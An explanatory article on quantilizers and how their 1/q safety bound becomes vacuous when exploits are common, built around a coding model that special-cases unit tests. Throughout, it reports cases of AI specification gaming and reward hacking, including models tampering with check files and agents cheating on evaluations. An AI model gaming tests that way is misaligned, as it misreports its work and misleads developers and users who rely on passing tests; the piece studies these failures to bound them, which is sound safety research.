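# Why the quantilizer safety bound depends on how often the base distribution contains exploits

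## What is a quantilizer, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that chooses at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. It starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, ranks them by some score, and picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best tenth or hundredth. The name comes from "quantile", the statistical term for a cut-off that separates a given fraction of a distribution from the rest.

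Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Her first post on them dates from that September, according to GreaterWrong's index *Quantilization*. MIRI then announced her paper, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", in *New paper* (2015), and the paper appeared in 2016 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society.

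### Why maximizing an imperfect score goes wrong

The "maximizers" in Taylor's title are the standard theoretical model of an agent. A maximizer estimates the score each available action would bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. This works well if the score includes everything the designers care about. As an example of an incomplete score, Taylor describes a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market. Its score doesn't account for market crashes, so if the most profitable plan would cause one, the system chooses that plan even over a harmless one that earns a cent less.

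A maximizer can find such plans even if they are rare, because it searches for extreme scores, and that is where the errors of an imperfect score tend to collect. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In a mild form of the law, a basketball team picked by height alone will probably disappoint, because height is only loosely correlated with skill, though it is still somewhat useful as a guide. In the form the paper calls extremal Goodhart, the score and the goal agree across the ordinary range of actions but diverge outside it, and hard optimization leads outside it. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem, since it never reaches the region where the two diverge.

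Machine learning has produced many small cases, and Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, had gathered about 60 of them. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a program playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled, hitting the same ones, and never finished the race. Krakovna and colleagues point out that better algorithms can make this worse, because a weak one may never find the intricate trick and so ends up closer to what the designer intended. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a deliberately built case. A simulated cleaning agent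 earned reward for what a cheap sensor reported rather than for what it had actually cleaned, and a standard learning algorithm found two separate ways to exploit the difference without being pushed towards either.

Fixing the score sometimes works, but even the Lego task needs more conditions than one would first write down (the red block must be the right way up and line up with the blue one), and tasks outside a simulator need far more. Taylor's proposal leaves the score imperfect and limits how strongly the agent can optimize it.

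### A coding system as the running example

Suppose a language model writes a program from a description of a task, and automated tests run the program on a few inputs and count how many answers are right. The users want a program that works on every input. This setup is close to current practice. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers train the leading coding models on real software projects and treat passing a set of tests as the reward for solving the task.

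The base distribution is the probability distribution over actions that the quantilizer samples from. In the coding example, it gives the probability that the model writes each attempt when nobody selects among them. Taylor's example used human actions, weighted by how likely a person is to perform each. The proxy score, U, is the imperfect measure used to rank the actions. In the coding example, it is the number of tests passed.

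The cost of an action, written c, is the harm it causes that the proxy score doesn't measure, and it is never negative. A program that does its job has a cost of zero, while one that passes the tests and then corrupts a customer's records has a large cost. The designers don't have to know how to specify c, since if they could, they would have included it in the score.

An exploit is an action that scores well through gaming, deception or getting round a rule, without doing what was wanted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a similar test, which requires that the developers or users did not intend the action and that the evaluation gives it a high score. The paper's cases go well beyond programming. In one, a model short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter can reach it by logging another person's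 sale as its own.

For the coding system, the exploit will be special-casing. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which measures how readily language models exploit tests, uses the term for code that checks which test is running and returns a result to match. Suppose the task is to sort any list of numbers, and the test file contains three lists. A special-cased program checks for those three lists and returns a stored answer for each, so it passes every test even though it cannot sort.

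The exploit rate ε is the probability that one draw from the base distribution is an exploit. Suppose ε = 0.01 for the coding system.

The figure of 1 in 100 is invented but plausible. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini model arithmetic puzzles in a setting where it could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files that defined and checked it. They collected about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Roughly 1.2% of those had passed without solving the puzzle. o4-mini had already been trained well beyond pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so this result doesn't directly measure how often a pretrained model would cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's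 GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those scenarios were meant to detect cheating, so the rates may not carry over to everyday work, but 1 in 100 is hardly a pessimistic choice.

### How a quantilizer picks an action

The last quantity, q, sets how much of the base distribution the quantilizer samples from. It ranks actions by proxy score and samples only from the top fraction q of the distribution. An agent with q = 0.1 is a 0.1-quantilizer.

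With q = 0.1, the coding system could work as follows. The model writes 1,000 attempts at the same task. The tests score all of them, and the system sorts them from best to worst, throws away the bottom 900 and draws one of the remaining 100 by lottery. That attempt is its answer. Many attempts will tie, since dozens may pass every test, and the order among ties can be arbitrary. (The quantilizer of the theory applies the same cut to the whole probability distribution, which a sample of 1,000 only approximates.)

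The top tenth here means a tenth of the probability, not a tenth of the distinct programs. If the model writes the same solution in 50 of 1,000 attempts, that solution holds 50 places in the ranking, and if all 50 are in the top 100, it has a 50 in 100 chance of being submitted. Common behaviour therefore keeps its weight relative to rare behaviour within the top tenth. The quantilizer ignores the scores when it picks from those 100 attempts, so the first is as likely to be chosen as the hundredth. A maximizer would always submit the first. If that attempt ranks first because it exploits an unusual flaw in the tests, and no other attempt exploits the same flaw, the quantilizer submits it one time in a hundred.

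Anyone who can sample from a language model and score the results can run this procedure at moderate values of q. GreaterWrong nonetheless describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, which seems fair for very small q, at least for the simple version. At q = one in a million, the system would need about a million attempts to get one in the top slice.

The value of q moves the agent between imitation and maximization. At q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, good attempts and bad alike. As q approaches 0, the random draw narrows to the highest-scoring action, and the agent becomes a maximizer. Even then, it chooses only among actions to which the base distribution gives some probability, as *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes explicit. The hope is that intermediate values of q produce a system more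 useful than a copy of a person and more predictable than a maximizer.

### The 1/q bound and its appeal

Taylor showed that a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of drawing an action straight from the base distribution, so the limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. This is because keeping only the top fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The limit is a worst case, and the actual expected cost may be far lower, as it will be if the high-scoring actions are mostly sound. The bound holds for any non-negative cost, including harms that nobody thought to list, whereas most ways of making an agent safer require someone to specify the danger.

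Demski and Garrabrant show how an operator could use the bound to set q. The operator divides the average cost of ordinary behaviour by the largest average cost they would tolerate. If ordinary attempts do $2 of hidden damage on average and the operator can tolerate $20, q should be 0.1. Demski and Garrabrant are not comfortable with this arrangement, because somebody has to estimate the $2, and because lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

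Quantilizers attracted interest mainly because they are unlikely to choose strange strategies, even ones that score highly. MIRI gives the example of an AI system asked to cure cancer. One way to lower cancer rates is to raise the rate of some other fatal disease, so that people die before they develop tumours. A carelessly written score might rank this plan first, and a maximizer would then adopt it. People asked to work on cancer would almost never propose it. If they did so one time in a billion, a 0.01-quantilizer built on their behaviour would choose the plan at most one time in ten million, however high its score. The same arithmetic applies to plans to seize money or computing power on a huge scale, which might help with almost any goal but which ordinary people given ordinary tasks do not attempt.

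Taylor's design also answered an objection to satisficing, an older idea in which an agent accepts any action that clears some threshold of adequacy. The definition allows a satisficer to clear the threshold by building a maximizer and handing it the job, which would undermine the apparent safety of an agent that can stop at good enough. A quantilizer has some protection against this, provided that delegating to a maximizer is rare in the base distribution. In his 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey counted quantilization among the best innovations in AI safety up to then, and thought the field had paid it too little attention.

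The cancer example works because people hardly ever choose the dangerous plan. Carey states the underlying assumption that a teacher may forget to include some possible failure in the score, but ought not to leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. People do leave such things out, though. Krakovna and colleagues mention the student who copies a classmate's homework to get the mark without learning, which is not unusual. A commenter on Carey's post brought up teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores and who can raise those scores by teaching to the test. A reply conceded that all of them might exploit the measure as far as they could. Hiring at random from the top tenth of such a group would offer little protection against this.

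The coding system has a milder version of the same problem. One attempt in a hundred special-cases the tests, and it ranks among the best because it passes them all. A strategy that people use once in a billion times is still negligible after its probability is multiplied by 100. But if the base distribution contains the exploit once in every hundred draws, the same multiplication raises the bound on its probability to 1, which guarantees nothing.

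## Where does the factor of 1/q come from, and what does it assume?

The factor of 1/q comes from rescaling the probabilities of the remaining actions so that they add up to 1 again after the quantilizer has discarded the lower-scoring ones. The proof first bounds how much each probability can grow, then uses that bound to limit the expected cost.

### The proof

Write p(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. If a ranks above the cut-off, Q(a) = p(a)/q. If it ranks below, Q(a) = 0. A common action may also straddle the cut-off, because only part of its probability fits into the top fraction q. It then gets whatever probability is left over, which cannot be more than p(a)/q. So for every action:

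Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

The inequality means that the ratio Q(a)/p(a), the action's amplification factor, never exceeds 1/q. The table shows this for the coding system with q = 0.1 and three tests. The percentages are invented, apart from the 1% exploit rate assumed earlier.

| Attempt | Base distribution | 0.1-quantilizer | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all three tests by special-casing | 1% | 10% | 10 |
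| Passes all three tests and works | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Passes two tests | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Passes one test or none | 74% | 0% | 0 |

The attempts that pass every test make up 6 of the 10 percentage points in the top tenth. The other 4 come from the attempts that pass two tests, only some of which fall in the top tenth.

An agent's expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its cost. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) preserves its direction, because c(a) is never negative. Adding up over all actions then gives:

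Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't use any property of the score, so the bound would hold even if an adversary had written the score.

How close the quantilizer's average harm comes to the limit depends on which actions cause the harm. Suppose each special-cased program does $200 of damage and no other program does any. The base distribution then causes $2 of damage on average, and the 0.1-quantilizer causes $20, which is exactly the limit. If the damage comes from the programs that pass two tests, at $10 each, the base average is still $2 but the quantilizer's is only $4. If only the lowest-scoring programs do damage, the quantilizer avoids it. Exploits tend to resemble the first case because they score well by definition.

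### Why no other rule gets a better score

Taylor also proved a converse. Suppose all a designer knows about the possible harms is that the base distribution is acceptable. The designer therefore requires the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible cost function. If one action a has a cost of 1/p(a) and all others have zero cost, the base distribution's expected cost is 1. An agent that takes a with probability P(a) has an expected cost of P(a)/p(a), which the requirement limits to 1/q, so P(a) can be at most p(a)/q. The same argument works for every action, so any rule that meets the requirement must respect the quantilizer's ceiling.

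The agent must therefore never take an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, since such an action could cause an arbitrarily large loss without raising the base distribution's average loss. Carey applies this to systems that maximize a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behaviour. If such a system settles on one action from a continuous range, where each exact action has a base probability of zero, its possible loss has no limit.

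Quantilizing gets the highest expected score possible under the ceiling by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches 1. Any other permitted rule gives some probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its ceiling, so moving probability from the first to the second would raise the expected score.

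Financial mathematics has the same result as a theorem about conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, prove that this average equals the largest expected loss that reweighting the possible outcomes can produce if no outcome becomes more than 10 times as likely. Applied to scores instead of losses, the theorem means that no agent under the same tenfold limit can beat the average score of the top tenth of the base distribution, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer gets. Applied to costs, it shows that the expected cost can't exceed the average cost of the costliest fraction q of the base distribution, which is a tighter limit than the 1/q bound. For the $200 programs and q = 0.001, the tighter limit is $200, while the 1/q bound allows an expected cost of $2,000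 even though no program does more than $200 of damage.

MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper describes quantilization as optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this sense. The result applies only to a designer with no further information about the harms. A designer who could recognise special-cased programs would do better to remove them before the quantilizer samples.

### The score as an estimate that an adversary can corrupt

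Taylor derived the same agent from Goodhart's law. In this version, U estimates an action's true value. It may be badly wrong about particular actions, but its average error over the base distribution is at most k. An adversary who knows how the agent chooses then decides how the error is distributed across actions.

If the agent always takes the same action, the adversary puts all the error on that action. An action with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 could be overrated by 1,000 times k without pushing the average error above k. The agent loses less if it spreads its choices across actions. The adversary then does the most damage by putting all the error on the action with the highest amplification factor, and the agent loses k times that factor. For a quantilizer, the highest factor is 1/q, so its guaranteed true value is its expected score minus k/q. Among rules with the same highest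 amplification factor, the quantilizer has the best expected score and therefore the best guarantee.

We still have to choose q. Suppose a program appears to be worth $100 if it passes all three tests, $60 if it passes two, and nothing otherwise. The probabilities from the first table then give the following guarantees.

| q | Expected score | Guarantee if k = $2 | Guarantee if k = $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
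| 1 (imitation) | $18 | $16 | $15 |
| 0.26 | $69 | $62 | $58 |
| 0.1 | $84 | $64 | $54 |
| 0.06 | $100 | $67 | $50 |
| 0.01 | $100 | −$100 | −$200 |

With an average error of $2, the best choice is to sample only from programs that pass every test (q = 0.06), but at $3 it is better to include all programs that pass at least two (q = 0.26). Lowering q below 0.06 increases the possible loss and gains nothing, because every program in the top slice already has a perfect score. Taylor's version also allows the agent to do nothing, which is better when the guarantee is negative.

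The assumption of an adversary is also why the agent should choose at random. For an ordinary maximizer, randomizing among actions can never beat taking the best single action, so a maximizer able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove any randomness. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a theoretical post that builds on Taylor's result, points out that this reasoning fails for an agent that plans for the worst error consistent with what it knows, because such an agent does better by randomizing.

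The post also shows that the best rule depends on how one measures the error. A limit on the average size of the error leads to quantilizing. A limit on the average squared error leads to a greedier rule, which multiplies each action's base probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold. If only the largest error anywhere in the base distribution is limited, the agent should take the best action found there.

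The rule for squared errors is close to the method that Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for choosing among a language model's answers. Their method samples from approximately the same distribution, and they measure the scoring model's error by its average square over the base model's answers. They also prove that, for any selection method, there are cases where it falls short of a better policy by an amount that grows with the scoring error and with how far that policy departs from the base model.

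A quantilizer bound based on squared errors can be looser than the ordinary one. It reduces the multiplier from 1/q to its square root, but it also replaces the average error with the root-mean-square, which rare large harms inflate. Suppose programs do $200 of damage 1% of the time and none otherwise. The average is $2, but the root-mean-square is $20. At q = 0.1, the ordinary bound is $20, while the squared version gives about $63.

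*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes "accurate on average" precise in another way, by requiring the score to correlate with true value over the base distribution. In one of the paper's simulations, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, and the score is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the system optimizes the score, its cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely, and the drivers stuck behind them wait indefinitely.

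The correlation can be high and the top of the ranking still wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third (the hack) | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88, but a maximizer still picks the hack. A 0.5-quantilizer picks the hack 4% of the time and the first output 96% of the time. Its average quality is 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the base distribution. At q = 0.02, the quantilizer always picks the hack, and quality falls to 0.4.

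Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies here. Measure the gains in score and in true value in standard deviations under the base distribution, and let r be the correlation. Then:

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how far the agent's distribution departs from the base distribution, and for a quantilizer it is at most 1/q − 1. In the three-output example, the formula guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.09 for the 0.5-quantilizer, and it actually rises by 0.14. At q = 0.02, the formula allows quality to fall by up to 0.37, and it actually falls by 0.34. So the theorem is informative in both cases, but an operator would have to know the correlation to use it.

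### A small base cost and an exact q

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so it is useful only if that cost is small. Rare disasters can make the expected cost large without anyone noticing. Suppose one attempt in a million destroys records worth $1 billion. This adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every attempt and $10,000 to the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer, yet a trial of 10,000 attempts would include no such loss about 99 times in 100. If possible losses grow fast enough as they become rarer, the expected cost is infinite and the bound sets no limit.

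The proof also assumes that the agent samples from exactly the top fraction q of the true base distribution. According to Carey, a working system doesn't meet this assumption because it has only samples from the base distribution and only approximates the top fraction.

Sampling alone does not break the ceiling, at least when the system submits one of the attempts it drew. Suppose the coding system writes 1,000 attempts and picks one of the best 100 at random. Each attempt is program a with probability p(a), and no attempt has more than a 1 in 100 chance of being picked. Over 1,000 attempts, the probability of submitting a is at most 1,000 × p(a) × 1/100, or 10 times p(a), as in the theory.

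The weaker assumption is that the model imitates people accurately. In Carey's experiments, neural networks learned from recordings of people playing simple games, and a network can do things that the players never did. If a model of human behaviour takes some harmful action three times as often as people do, a 0.1-quantilizer built on it may take that action up to 30 times as often as people do. If the model takes a harmful action that people never take, human behaviour sets no limit on the harm. The proof also covers only a single choice, so a system that quantilizes many times in a row needs a separate analysis.

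### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

Much of the guarantee depends on the assumption that cost is never negative. Carey drops this assumption in what he calls the robust reward problem, where an action's true performance is its score U plus a hidden reward I that the agent doesn't know. The hidden reward can be negative, which makes it a cost in the sense used so far, or positive. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, which Carey calls k-adequate if their hidden reward averages at least −k. The aim is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed performance over all hidden rewards for which the demonstrations are k-adequate.

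If hidden reward is never positive, the problem is the same as Taylor's. A quantilizer's expected performance is at least E[U] − k/q, where E[U] is its own expected score, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

If an action may have hidden benefits of up to b, the guarantee weakens by a further b(1 − q)/q. Each action's shortfall from the best possible hidden reward, b − I, is never negative and averages at most b + k over the demonstrations, so the quantilizer's average shortfall is at most (b + k)/q. Its expected hidden reward is therefore at least b − (b + k)/q, which rearranges to Carey's result. With k = $2, b = $5 and q = 0.1, the possible hidden loss rises from $20 to $65. Even modest hidden benefits can matter more than the average harm, because the quantilizer may lose them when it discards most of the base distribution.

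Quantilizing stops being the best strategy if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't. Suppose the scores are those in the coding example, k = $2, and no hidden loss can exceed $30. A maximizer picks a $100 program, so it is guaranteed at least $70. The 0.1-quantilizer has an expected score of $84 but is guaranteed only $54, because an adversary can attach a $30 loss to every program the quantilizer might choose and offset those losses in the average with large hidden benefits on programs the quantilizer never chooses. Imitation guarantees $16. If losses can reach $200 instead, the guarantee falls to −$100 for the maximizer and −$116 for the quantilizer, but stays at $16 for imitation.

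Carey proves that when only losses are limited, no strategy can guarantee more than the better of optimization and imitation. The proof treats any strategy as a mixture of the demonstrations and something else. The adversary imposes the maximum loss on the other part, so the strategy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the guarantees for imitation and optimization.

If actions can be arbitrarily harmful or arbitrarily beneficial, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. An adversary can make the first harmful and the second beneficial, so that their effects cancel on average in the demonstrations but not in the agent's behaviour. The adversary can make these effects, and therefore the agent's expected loss, as large as it likes. This applies to a 0.9-quantilizer as much as to a 0.01-quantilizer.

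### Butterfly effects

Taylor had already noticed a version of this problem. One way to define an action's cost is how much worse it turns out than doing nothing, or zero if it turns out better. This keeps the cost non-negative, but it counts harms and ignores benefits. Taylor worried that most ordinary actions might be either very good or very bad in the long run through unintended consequences. For example, leaving for work a minute later changes which cars meet at a junction, and the effects spread from there.

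Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do $1 million of good and the other half do $1 million of harm. The expected cost counts only the harm, so it is $500,000 per action, even though the average effect is zero. The 1/q bound starts from that $500,000 and allows for the possibility that every action in the quantilizer's top slice comes from the harmful half. The quantilizer would then cause harm without the benefits that offset it in ordinary behaviour.

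This does not happen if the score is unrelated to the long-run effects, because the top slice then contains the same mixture as the rest, and harms and benefits still cancel. The worry also depends on how predictable the effects are. If nobody could tell the harmful actions from the beneficial ones, each action would have an expected effect of about zero, and so a small cost. Taylor's concern was that a superintelligent system could tell them apart. MIRI lists ordinary actions with very high or very low expected value among the cases in which quantilizers behave poorly, and Taylor left open how serious the problem would be in practice.

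The assumption is probably a minor one for the coding system, because any merits of a program that the tests don't measure, such as readability, are small next to the damage a faulty program can do. It is much harder to defend for an agent that runs a company or advises a government, where ordinary decisions often have large effects, both good and bad.

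## What does the bound promise when exploits are already common?

Taylor's result limits the quantilizer's expected cost. It also limits how often the quantilizer picks an exploit, if we give every exploit a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0. An agent's expected cost is then just the probability that it picks an exploit. For the base distribution this is the exploit rate, ε, and for the quantilizer it is the exploit share. The 1/q bound becomes:

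exploit share ≤ min(1, ε/q)

The 1 is there only because no probability can exceed 100%. With the coding system's exploit rate of 1%, the limits are:

| q | Attempts kept out of 1,000 | Limit on the exploit share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100% |

About 10 of every 1,000 attempts special-case the tests. Those 10 can make up at most 2% of the kept attempts if the system keeps 500, but all of them if it keeps only 10. For smaller values of q, ε/q exceeds 100%, reaching 200% at q = 0.005. The bound is therefore vacuous when q is no larger than ε, because it is then consistent with any rate of cheating from 0% to 100%. The actual rate depends on how the exploits rank against honest work.

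The bound can be uninformative about one kind of behaviour and still limit another. A 0.01-quantilizer with no guarantee against special-casing is still guaranteed to be very unlikely to choose the one-in-a-billion cancer plan. MIRI cautioned in 2015 that quantilization depends strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution, and that dependence is easiest to see in the exploit rate.

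A quantilizer can lose its guarantee while its behaviour is still fairly close to the base distribution. Researchers often measure the distance between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a quantilizer is at most log₂(1/q) bits. Each halving of q raises this limit by one bit. An exploit with a base probability of 1 in 100 can become certain after 6.6 bits of selection, while one with a base probability of one in a billion needs 30. A limit on distance alone therefore gives little protection against common exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that is already close to ordinary behaviour. In Wahi's example, a revised prompt used vocabulary that the judging model scored highly. The pass rate for the answers' reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but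 the system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

### When do exploits reach the limit?

If q is larger than ε and all the exploits rank above the cut-off, the exploit share equals ε/q, even if the exploits don't rank first. In the earlier example with three tests, special-cased programs tied with working ones, but the 0.1-quantilizer's exploit share still reached its limit of 10% because the slice was wide enough to include both.

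The limit holds exactly at every q only if every exploit outranks every honest action. Suppose the coding system breaks ties by running time. A program that looks up a stored answer will usually finish before one that sorts the list, so the special-cased programs move to the top. At q = 0.02 they fill half the slice. At q = 0.01 they fill all of it, so the quantilizer never submits a working program, even though 5 attempts in 100 work and pass every test.

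This ordering is less contrived than it may sound. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, point out that random choice would achieve nothing if errors in the reward were scattered at random. They worry about cases where the errors occur in exactly the states the agent seeks out. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward, so nothing else the robot could do would score higher.

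### How much selection does a given exploit rate allow?

An operator will usually start from the exploit share they can tolerate, δ, and ask how small q can be. Rearranging the bound gives:

q ≥ ε/δ

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, q must be at least 0.2. This follows Demski and Garrabrant's rule for setting q from the average and tolerable cost, with harm counted in exploits instead of dollars.

At q = 0.2, the coding system can discard no more than 80% of its attempts. In the earlier example, 5% of attempts work, 1% special-case the tests, and 20% pass two tests out of three. The top fifth of attempts then includes all the working programs, but they make up only a quarter of it, and most of the rest fail a test. At q = 0.06, five in six submitted programs would work, but the limit on special-casing would rise from 5% to 17%. An operator who insists on the 5% limit therefore gives up most of the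 benefit of having tests.

The table gives the smallest permitted q for other combinations.

| Exploit rate ε | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 10% | 1 | none | none |

A value of 1 allows imitation but no selection. "None" means that even imitation is ruled out, because ordinary behaviour already exceeds the tolerance. Throughout the bottom right of the table, the quantilizer is no use to an operator who wants a guarantee and has no other information.

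Demski and Garrabrant compare the base distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be safe because the heap is large. If one apple in 1,000 is rotten, someone who accepts a 5% risk can pick at random from the 20 best-looking apples, even if the rotten one looks best. If ten are rotten, they have to pick at random from the 200 best-looking apples to keep the risk at 5%.

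Because only the ratio of ε to δ matters, an operator who cuts the exploit rate by some factor can cut q by the same factor. Suppose a filter catches nine in ten special-cased programs before the quantilizer samples, and never removes a working one. The exploit rate falls to about 0.1%, and the smallest permitted q falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Every program in the top 2% passes all three tests, so at least 95% of submissions now work, up from 25%. Underestimating ε raises the possible risk in the same proportion. If the true exploit rate is 3%, a system set to q = 0.2 may exploit the tests 15% of the time.

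The rule also treats ε as fixed, but in a group of people it may change with q. A comment on *When to use quantilization* considers the teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If the pay depends only on clearing a suitable threshold, good teachers have little reason to teach to the test, since they expect to clear it anyway, while bad teachers do it to improve their chances. By the same reasoning, a stricter threshold would tempt more of the good teachers. Suppose 5% of candidates game the measure when half of them will be hired, and 30% do when only a tenth will be. The limit on the share of gamers among those hired then rises from 10% to 300%, whereas it would rise only to 50% if the rate stayed at 5%. If developers don't train a language model on the selected outputs, its ε doesn't change with q, which is one point in favour of using a model as the base distribution.

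### Harms of different sizes

Counting exploits gives the same weight to a program that games a test and one that deletes a customer's records. When harms differ in size, a quantilizer's worst-case expected harm is exactly the conditional value at risk, which Ang and colleagues studied. Here, that is the average harm of the most harmful fraction q of the base distribution. A quantilizer does this much harm on average if the score happens to rank the most harmful actions first.

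Researchers in robotics and planning use the same measure. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi service. The direct route through the city centre is fastest on average but occasionally extremely slow, so an operator concerned about the worst journeys may prefer another route.

Suppose a base distribution contains three kinds of harm, with invented figures:

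| Harm | Base probability | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Deceiving the user | 0.5% | 20 | 0.10 |
| Catastrophe | 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.10 |

The expected cost of an ordinary action is 0.25. In the exact worst case for a given q, catastrophes fill the slice first, followed by deception, then gaming, and then harmless actions if any room is left.

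| q | 1/q bound | Exact worst case | What fills the slice in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% gaming, 5% deception, 0.01% catastrophe, the rest harmless |
| 0.01 | 25 | about 20.5 | 49.9% gaming, 50% deception, 0.1% catastrophe |
| 0.001 | 250 | about 120 | 99% deception, 1% catastrophe |

At q = 0.1 the two limits agree, because all the harmful actions together make up 5.501% of the base distribution and fit inside the slice. At q = 0.01 they no longer fit, but the 1/q bound still multiplies every harm by 100, which would give gaming a probability of 500%. The exact figure includes only the gaming that fits. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, uses a definition that includes this proportional treatment of an outcome that straddles the cut-off, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the measure's properties for discrete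 losses like these. If the only costs are 0 and 1, the exact worst case is min(1, ε/q), so the formula for the exploit share is a special case.

As q shrinks, the limits on common harms reach 100% first, at q = 0.05 for gaming and q = 0.005 for deception. The limit on catastrophe would not reach 100% until q = 0.00001, so it keeps growing in proportion to 1/q over the whole practical range. Catastrophes' share of the worst-case cost therefore rises from 40% at q = 0.1 to about 83% at q = 0.001.

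This could mislead an operator who monitors only the common exploits. Suppose the system already games the tests on nearly every task at q = 0.05. Reducing q further cannot make the gaming noticeably more frequent, so the operator may conclude that doing so adds little risk. But reducing q from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the limit on the probability of catastrophe from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100. In the worst case, gaming disappears at q = 0.001 because more harmful actions fill the slice instead.

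Mansouri ran into a similar limit when checking an image classifier on four equally weighted groups of pictures. The check averaged over the worst 5% of cases, but each group made up 25% of the total, so the average equalled the figure for the worst group. Averaging over a tail gives an auditor no extra information if a single common problem already fills it.

The exact worst case allows more selection than the 1/q bound. If the operator can tolerate an expected cost of 100, the bound requires q to be at least 0.0025, while the exact calculation allows q to be as low as about 0.00125. But the exact calculation requires the probability and cost of each harm, while the bound requires only the average cost under the base distribution.

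A cruder method may be enough for someone who can list a few harms. It caps each harm's probability at min(1, ε/q), where ε is that harm's own base rate, multiplies the cap by the harm's severity, and adds up the results. In the example, this gives 2.5, 21 and 121, close to the exact figures. It never underestimates the worst case for the listed harms, because the true worst case has to fit all of them into the same slice.

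### A theorem about corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues found a similar limit in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They assume that some of those rewards are false. The agent moves among a finite number of states, such as rooms. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one. A state is corrupt if the two rewards differ, as they do in the shower example.

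Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets per step, in the long run, than an agent that knew the truth from the start. Regret ranges from 0, when the agent does as well as possible, to 1, when it gets no reward but could have had the maximum. They prove that without some limit on the corruption, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any agent could have, because the agent can't tell which rewards are false. The robot might suspect that the shower's high reward is false, but it has equally good grounds to suspect that the reward for baking a cake is false and the shower's is real.

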